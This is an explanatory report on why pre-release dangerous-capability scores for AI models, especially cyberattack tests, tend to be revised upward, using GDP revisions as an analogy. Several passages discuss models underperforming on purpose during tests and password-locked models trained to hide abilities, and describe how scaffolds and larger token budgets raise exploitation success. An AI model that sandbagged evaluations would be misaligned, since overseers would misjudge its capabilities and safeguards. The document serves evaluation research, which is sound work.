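# Dangerous capability evaluations as early estimates that are later revised upward

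## What a launch evaluation measures and how it resembles an early economic estimate

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. AI developers and government institutes run such tests before a model's release, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. This pre-release result is called the launch score, and it often proves too low. Other people write better prompts, build better tools or let the model run for longer, and the unchanged model then scores higher. A result measured after release is called a later score, and the revision is the later score minus the launch score, on a stated scale.

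Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A statistical agency publishes a first estimate of national output within weeks of a quarter's end and revises it for years afterwards. Economists keep every version of the estimate, test whether the revisions were predictable, and sometimes correct the first estimate before the revisions arrive. How much AI evaluators can use these methods depends on what a launch score measures, which is easiest to see by following one evaluation from start to finish.

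### From a threat to a score

An evaluation begins by identifying threats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at Google DeepMind work out plausible ways in which a particular kind of attacker could do severe harm with a model, then use these to derive the capabilities to test for. If they overlook a danger at this stage, no later step can reveal it.

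Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they choose tasks that stand in for the threat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of cyber tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The other, The Last Ones, is a single 32-step exercise, which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as an attack on a corporate network. Such tasks can understate the threat because a real setting may allow approaches the evaluators never tested for, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes. They can also overstate it, since a practice network with nobody defending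 it is easier to attack than a guarded one.

The evaluator also has to decide which version of the model to test. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse a hacking task it could have done, and the refusal counts as a failure. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may have access to versions without safety training, or may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous skill. They also say a model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose.

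A language model by itself produces text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, a program around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in repeated steps. McFadyen and colleagues ran one simple scaffold across the five benchmarks of their main experiment, none of them about cybersecurity. AISI had already collected the cyber results under a nearly identical protocol. In the main experiment, the model could run commands and Python code on tasks that required them. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. An attempt could fail if the summary left out a password found earlier. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. The researchers deliberately kept their methods plain to find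 a lower bound on what simple elicitation achieves.

Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one attempt. AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each capture-the-flag attempt and 100 million for The Last Ones. Published evaluations often allow far less. The reported limit on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer counts as a failure, even if the model was close to finishing. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the computing that the model may use. AISI likewise objects that a single score doesn't show how much computing the agent had.

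A model's results vary between attempts, so evaluators repeat each task. AISI made only five independent attempts per task. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% by the usual 5% statistical standard, because a model with that rate would fail all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The average success rate measures how often a user who tries once would succeed. For an attacker who can keep trying, a better measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%.

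Evaluators also choose how to grade attempts. A capture-the-flag task is all or nothing, so an attempt that finds the weakness but never reaches the flag scores zero. The Last Ones gives partial credit for the share of its 32 steps completed. In both tests, the model was told whether it had finished the task but not how close it had come. A model that isn't told whether it has finished may score lower. Some evaluators convert their results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability.

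The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Shah and colleagues define levels of capability at which misuse could occur and map each to a concrete score on the tests. A score below the threshold supports an argument that the model lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards. A developer can set the threshold for protective measures below the score it considers dangerous, leaving a safety margin. If the launch score underestimates the model's capability, the actual margin is smaller than the developer thinks.

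### Reading the score as a lower bound

Most of these choices can lower a score more easily than they can raise it, so evaluators usually read a launch score as a lower bound. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, but a failure shows only that this version of the model did not succeed with this scaffold, these prompts and this budget. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best a model can do, and conclude that testing cannot establish an upper bound.

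They do accept a weaker standard for misuse. To rule it out, an evaluator only has to outperform the people who might attempt it, so if a team with more skill and better access than the attackers fails, that is some evidence that the attackers would fail too. But it is hard to know whether the team really is better. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own staff, and attackers can keep trying after the evaluators have stopped.

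The tasks a model has solved are a safe lower bound on what it can do. It is reasonable to presume that its whole score is also a lower bound, both on its capability and on the danger in the world, but this is less certain. An average over five attempts can exceed the long-run rate by luck, and success on a practice network may not carry over to a defended one.

### First estimates, vintages and nowcasts

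The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first, or advance, estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces, about 30 days after each quarter ends. Much of the data has not arrived by then. Clements and Galvão (2019) report in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that a quarter of the components in the advance estimate rest on extrapolated trends. The share is still 13% at the third estimate, two months later. The BEA then publishes annual updates and, about every five years, a comprehensive update.

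The third quarter of 2026 is a current example. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized growth at 3.4% on 29 October. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because of higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. Growth before adjusting for inflation rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, and a lower estimate of inflation accounts for the rest of the revision. The 0.9-point revision was large compared with the average change between the advance and third estimates from 2000 to 2024, which BEA's *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) puts at 0.52 points, counting rises and falls alike. The third estimate for this quarter is due on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

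Economists call the set of estimates as they stood on a given date a vintage. The October vintage and the late November vintage give different growth rates for the same three months. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, describes the standard table for storing them, with a column for each vintage and a row for each quarter, so each row gives the history of one number. The US government first put growth in consumer spending for the second quarter of 1973 at 0.8% and was still revising the figure thirty years later. It had fallen to −1.3% by July 1982 and was revised to −0.2% in December 2003.

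Several of those later changes came from what economists call benchmark revisions, which can introduce new methods and definitions as well as better data. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a method revision, a change in the estimate caused by new tasks, grading or statistical methods. For example, removing ten broken tasks may raise the average score even though nobody has found a better way to use the model. A record that mixes such changes with real gains from elicitation will mislead readers.

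Economists also ask whether anyone could have predicted a revision. They describe revisions either as news, meaning information that nobody could have foreseen when the agency made the estimate, or as noise, meaning the gradual removal of error from the first measurement. An estimate is efficient if nothing known when the agency made it would have predicted its revision. A launch score would not be efficient if everyone already knew that the test's token budget was too small.

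A nowcast estimates a present quantity before the full data on it are available, which for GDP means before the first official figure. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *GDPNow* (2026) is a statistical model that adds up forecasts for 13 components of GDP. Its nowcasts for a quarter start about 90 days before the advance estimate and stop just before it appears. On 3 September 2026, the model estimated third-quarter growth at 4.7% (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Two weeks later its estimate was 5.1%, well above other nowcasts, as Chinn (2026) noted in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*.

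By this usage, a launch score is a first official figure if the evaluator means it only as a report of what the model did in the test, since the test measured that directly. It becomes a nowcast when someone reads it as an estimate of eventual capability, which nobody has measured at launch. Eventual capability is what a released model can do for a stated kind of user, with a stated budget, by a stated date.

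The September figures also show why an estimate needs a stated target. GDPNow's 4.7% was 1.3 points above the advance estimate, which it is designed to predict, but only 0.4 points above the second estimate. It was closer to the second estimate than BEA's own advance figure was.

### Three quantities an evaluator might be estimating

For an AI model, the possible targets differ much more. An evaluator might want to know how the model performs under the tested setup, in which case repeating the test would give the same result apart from chance. The evaluator might instead want to know how the model performs under the best methods known today, including scaffolds and prompts that the test did not use. Or the target might be eventual capability, which also covers performance with methods that people will invent before a stated date.

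Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity evaluation whose first result was later revised upward. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

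Suppose an evaluator had reported on GPT-4 Turbo on the day the Naptime results came out, for a user who gets one attempt. Measured performance was 5% under the original setup and at least 71% under the best methods known. Eventual capability a year later was uncertain. It could hardly be below 71%, because the new scaffold would still exist, and it could be as high as 100%, because repeated attempts had shown that no flaw in the set was beyond the model. An evaluator who expected some further progress might have forecast 85%, which later tests could have checked.

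Comparing two models requires knowing their performance under the same setup, even a weak one. A developer choosing safeguards for a model that will be on sale for a year needs to know its eventual capability, but a launch score measures only performance under the tested setup.

### The fixed past

The strongest objection to the comparison with economic estimates is that past output is fixed and only knowledge of it improves, whereas what people can make a model do also depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. By 25 November, the third quarter had been over for eight weeks and its output could no longer change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, accordingly described an economy with more momentum "than previously understood". BEA's *Revisions to GDP, GDI, and Their Major Components* acknowledges that nobody can ever observe the true value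 of GDP, but that value exists once the definitions are settled, and later estimates are attempts to get closer to it.

A model is also fixed after release, in that its weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change. Any prompt that would bring out a hidden skill was already possible at launch, so later prompts seem largely to reveal skills the model already had. This is less convincing for scaffolds, since a later scaffold may include tools or other models that did not exist at launch and that deserve part of the credit for a success. Treating the model's ability as fixed also makes the evaluator's target what the model could do with the best help imaginable, which has little practical use because no test will ever reach it. Naming a user, a budget and a date gives the evaluator a target that later tests can at least approach.

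Revisions to economic estimates and to capability evaluations also differ in direction. Clements and Galvão cite a comparison of 18 countries by the economist Zwijnenburg, in which the average revision to quarterly growth was not significantly different from zero for most countries, so rises and falls roughly cancelled. The best performance anyone has obtained from an unchanged model can hardly fall, because people keep the old methods when they find new ones. An evaluator should therefore expect revisions to be upward on average, which economists would take as evidence of bias in the first estimate.

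BEA also revises its estimates on a published schedule, using sources known in advance, such as tax records and the five-yearly Economic Census. Because this routine repeats every quarter, an economist who studies past revisions can reasonably expect the next round to be similar. Methods that raise a model's score are not invented on a schedule. An evaluator who uses earlier models' revisions to correct a new model's launch score therefore has to assume that people will keep finding better methods at about the same pace, and that they will put about as much work into the new model as they put into the old ones.

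## How better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning raise a released model's scores

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the main techniques for raising a released model's score into five groups: giving the model tools, changing its prompt, building a better scaffold, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. Each technique addresses a different cause of failure, so the size of the gain depends on why the model was failing.

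### How each technique turns failures into successes

Tools perform operations that the model does badly by itself. Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and several other programs. It outperformed GPT-3, a model 26 times its size, on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. It could also call a translation program, but Davidson and colleagues note that its translation scores did not significantly improve.

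A prompt can change how the model goes about a task. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step, so it can build on its intermediate results. Sometimes a prompt only has to state the goal. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on exercises in exploiting software flaws, using a prompt that didn't mention any flaw. Adding a sentence that told the model to find and exploit a flaw raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

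A scaffold controls what information reaches the model and what happens to its output. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, studied a scaffold that searches for documents twice before the model answers a question. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the second search repeated the question, and the model never received the page it needed in 128 attempts. In a revised scaffold, the second search used the name found by the first. The same model then received the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

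Choosing among several answers helps when a model is sometimes right and there is a way to pick out the right answer. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the most common answer wins. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the vote will nearly always be correct with enough attempts. But it will nearly always be wrong if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time. A reliable check on each answer avoids this problem, since one correct attempt is then enough. Many cybersecurity tasks allow such a check because it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked.

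Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it produces good responses more often. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned copy is a different model, so its score does not revise the original's launch score. But it does count towards eventual capability if the users in question can fine-tune the model.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a standard formula to show which abilities fine-tuning can bring out. When training rewards good responses but keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

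q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the original probability of response y, q(y) is its probability after training, and R(y) is its reward. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would now succeed about 60% of the time, but one that succeeded once in a million attempts would still succeed only about once in 7,000. Fine-tuning of this kind can make a rare ability look new, but it does little for an ability that the model almost never shows.

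The same distinction applies to scaffolds. On LawBench, a set of legal tasks, Kim and colleagues found that a better scaffold raised a model's single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. With 64 attempts per task, the advantage shrank to 3 points, because the old scaffold usually found the answer within that many tries. The new scaffold would therefore help a user who tries once much more than an attacker who can easily retry. The *Blow Out* question is different because retrying with the old scaffold was unlikely to help, however many attempts were allowed.

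### Converting a gain into training compute

A 10-point gain on a mathematics benchmark is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a hacking benchmark, so Davidson and colleagues convert gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance with the new technique. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to perform equally well without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a value of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

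One example is a verifier, a model fine-tuned to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. It outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version that had no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

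Some data allow an estimate of the gain itself, not just a lower bound. A verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step scored 8 percentage points higher than one trained only on final answers. On the same benchmark, about 200 times as much training compute had added 20 points. If performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better verifier raised the score as much as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute would, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. By the same rule, a compute-equivalent gain of 26 would add about 12 points on this benchmark. It might add far more or less on another, so evaluators cannot convert the figure into an expected revision unless they know how scores on that benchmark change with training compute.

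"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) measures the gain from a technique applied after training as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveys were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains varied greatly between tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute when people judged how well it did so, but it brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

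These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, but others are probably too high. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, came from comparisons with a large model that had received too little training for its size, and a recalculation with newer models gave smaller gains. A figure can also be high because extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure cannot be used when no model could do the task without a scaffold, as in many cyber evaluations.

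The survey is also from 2023. Developers now commonly train models before release to reason step by step and use tools, so launch scores already include much of the improvement these techniques once added.

### Large gains with unchanged models

The Project Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow test from 5% to 71%. Glazunov and Brand explain that the original test gave the model a program's source code and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, run calculations, observe the program and correct its mistakes over as many as 16 steps.

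"Project Naptime" reports improving scores on CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests by up to 20 times, from 0.05 with one attempt under the original setup to 1.00 with ten attempts under the new one. With one attempt each, the improvement was about 14 times. Extra attempts explain little of the gain, since GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 with 20 attempts at the original prompt, and all of those successes were partial solutions worth half marks.

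On the benchmark's other relevant test, which covers more advanced memory errors, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but much of this rise did not come from the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo had originally scored 0.16. Software that detects memory errors more consistently doubled its score to 0.32, even with the old prompt, and Naptime raised its single-attempt score only to 0.36. Glazunov and Brand then found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. Once they removed it, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 on one attempt, but from 0.32 to 0.55 when the model had 20 attempts. An evaluator who recorded only the headline figures would count the effect of changes to the test as a gain from elicitation.

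A more recent case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late November 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how, about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The team confirmed the result and compared Claude Code with the original scaffold on other Claude models.

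| Model | Score with the team's scaffold | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code than with the team's scaffold, even though the run cost less ($87 against $169, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard). Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, but the difference is only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and could be chance. The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in the team's scaffold had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Correcting grading errors and removing a broken task later raised the Opus 4.5 score by 17 points to 95%, but that increase was a method revision.

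Improving an agent need not take many resources either. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried five ways of improving an agent built on an openly available model, without help from people or stronger models. With eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, they raised its success rate on a set of capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. However, some of their methods require restarting a task after a failure, and they point out that an attacker cannot always do this because a real target may lock an account after several failed logins.

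### Evidence that later gains can be small

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much outsiders could improve a model that its developer had already trained to act as an agent. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, question answering and a little cybersecurity. In the same simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%.

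METR then tried to improve on the June version. It added tools, rewrote the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step so that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, could choose the best. The success rate rose to 38%. Each result had a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The changes may still have helped, since a rough calculation that treats the two results as independent puts the gain anywhere between zero and about 16 points.

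OpenAI changed the model's weights between the 5% and 30% scores, so the jump is not a revision of the first estimate. It does show how badly an evaluation run before the developer finishes training can underestimate the final model. The smaller gain is closer to what outsiders might add after release, but it may understate the possible gains in dangerous capabilities. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service, and it warned that dangerous tasks might be further from those OpenAI had trained for, leaving more room for improvement.

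In February 2026, METR checked whether its own scaffolds were limiting newer models' performance. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared their time horizons with those from its default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before it takes one.

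METR used bootstrap samples to check whether any difference might be luck. Each sample is drawn at random from the real results, with some repeated and others left out, so each gives slightly different time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex was slightly worse, but the usual standard for significance is below about 2.5%. Neither percentage measures the size of the difference. A shortage of tokens did not seem to explain the result either, since Opus 4.5 barely improved in Claude Code with four times the budget.

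Many programmers would find this surprising, because they credit Claude Code and Codex with much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025. The finding and their impression could both be right because, as METR notes, people mostly use these tools interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas its tests left the model to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. An autonomous test is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do by working with the model and correcting its mistakes.

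Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points but made no detectable difference on METR's tasks. The tasks were different, but so were the scaffolds that Claude Code replaced. Most likely, ReAct already brought out most of what the model could do on METR's tasks, while the CORE-Bench team's scaffold was lowering its score.

Some apparent gains also disappear outside the benchmark. Researchers now use AI agents to rewrite a scaffold repeatedly and keep whichever version scores best. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the resulting gains into three parts. They measured the effect of extra computing by giving the old scaffold as much computing as the new one used. They measured the effect of shortcuts that worked only on that benchmark by disabling them in the new scaffold. The remaining gain was the most that could reflect a general improvement.

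In the 21 cases where the gain was statistically significant, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for general improvement. In one case, the rewritten scaffold had become an ordinary program with rules for a set of simulated household tasks, and it achieved a perfect score on them without using the model. A later score of this kind does not measure the model's ability, so an evaluator should confirm a gain on tasks that nobody used to develop the scaffold.

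### Testing elicitation on deliberately hidden abilities

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability evaluators have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure performance with the password.

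For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn much less from a one-letter answer. On a fourth task, explaining errors in code, training on good examples never brought the model up to its performance with the password. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

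When the examples came from a weaker model, performance usually stayed well below the hidden level, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model before testing it for dangerous capabilities, so those tests may have missed some of what Claude 3 could do.

In tests on models trained to hide their abilities, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. The method requires only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

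These results probably overstate how easily fine-tuning can bring out abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the abilities unusually easy to recover. In a test with very small models, those that had learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators would have no examples to train on for an ability that exceeds what people can do, such as finding an unknown kind of software flaw.

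### When to expect a large gain

A large gain is most likely when the launch evaluation used a weak setup. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model in several scaffolds before release, including any that the developer sells with it. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists CORE-Bench scores for Opus 4.5 of 33% with a general-purpose scaffold and 42% and 78% with the other two. An evaluator who saw such a wide spread would have had reason not to rely on any single result. If several good scaffolds give similar scores, another large gain from scaffolding is less likely, although someone may still invent a better method.

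Missing tools or information are another warning sign, and evaluators can often find them by reading records of failed attempts. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes a scaffold for spreadsheet tasks that showed the model too little of each sheet. Changes that included a larger preview and a final check of the output raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 0.66 to 0.77. With improved prompts as well, this small model narrowly outperformed the much larger GPT-5.5 in a basic scaffold. But on most of the six datasets the researchers had used in their prompt work, the existing scaffold was already good enough or revising it changed little.

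Specialised tasks also leave more room for improvement, because developers are less likely to have trained the model for them. AISI has found that better scaffolds consistently improve results on its cyber evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found no gain for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, although the smaller Qwen3-30B gained 33 points.

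Recent work has found modest gains on tasks that researchers kept separate from development. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), an improved scaffold for a search benchmark raised the score of the model it was built around by 1.8 points and GPT-5.5's score by 4.0 points. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports larger gains for Claude Opus 4.6 on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, but they varied between runs of the search for a better scaffold. The best run reached 62.0%, an independent repeat reached 58.6%, and a run developed on different tasks reached 57.4%, which was 5.9 points above the original scaffold.

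It is less clear whether stronger models will gain more after release than weaker ones. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may rely less on scaffolds because developers will train them to act as agents, and the SWE-bench results fit that view. But Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from new techniques. Smaller models gained little from Naptime on a single attempt because they struggled to use its tools, and the newest Claude model gained the most on CORE-Bench. A scaffold that is too complicated to help today's models much may therefore help the next generation more.

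## How the computing allowed per task changes the score

A model with good tools and a good scaffold can still fail a task because it runs out of tokens. Anyone who can pay for a longer run can fix this without any new technique, by giving the same model a larger token budget in the same scaffold. A low token cap at launch is therefore one of the more predictable causes of a later revision.

### Why long tasks fail first

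Tasks that take people longer usually take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested model needed to solve it. The comparison covers 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use scaled with human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a person twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

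A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could do it, however many times they repeated the test.

The time a task takes a human expert is only a rough guide to the tokens a model needs to solve it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert eight hours or more.

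### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can run one long attempt or ten attempts of 1 million tokens each. In a long attempt, the model can explore, notice its mistakes and build on what it has found. Each separate attempt starts over, which helps if the model tends to commit early to a wrong approach. But if the task needs 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail.

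McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget. At the largest budgets they tested, splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, from 42% to 61%. It added only 3 points on FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Splitting helped only once the total reached about 9 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

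The best way to divide a token budget may also lie between one long session and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four AI agents for up to 100 million tokens on problems with no known best solution, where a model can keep improving its answer. At small budgets, several agents improved faster than they would have by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best result. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than they would have with restarts. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones. The rating differences imply that the three-session result would beat the single-session result about 82% of the time and the ten-session result about 89% of the time.

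These comparisons count the best of several attempts, so they apply to a user who can tell which attempt succeeded. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. With more attempts, at least one was more likely to be correct, but the models often failed to identify which one.

### How to read a capability curve

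To draw a capability curve, an evaluator runs each attempt up to a large cap and records its best score, sᵢ, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, κᵢ. The attempt counts as zero for any budget below κᵢ and as sᵢ for any larger budget. The curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where t is the token budget, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the model reached its best score within that budget and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget, provided that the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter cap.

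The slope at the cap shows whether the evaluator stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The 63% is then clearly a lower bound, though how far the curve would continue to rise is a separate problem of extrapolation. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either, because a different scaffold or a different division of the tokens might still help.

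McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. But a model needs to gain only 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget to meet this threshold. With 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough. Evaluators should therefore publish the slope as well as whether the curve is still rising.

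A curve built this way can never fall, because it credits each attempt with its best score so far. Li and colleagues instead made models keep working until they had used up each budget, then measured accuracy. Accuracy often rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because models lost correct answers they had found earlier. Their models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a capability curve shows what a user could get by recognising a good answer when it appears, which may be more than the model delivers at the end of a long run.

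### Larger budgets in cyber evaluations

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests by AISI and Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action by the model. Both condensed the earlier part of long runs.

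Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase, about 5 points per doubling, could take the model past a safety threshold.

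The long attempts were inexpensive. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from less than $1 for easier tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. An evaluation's cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

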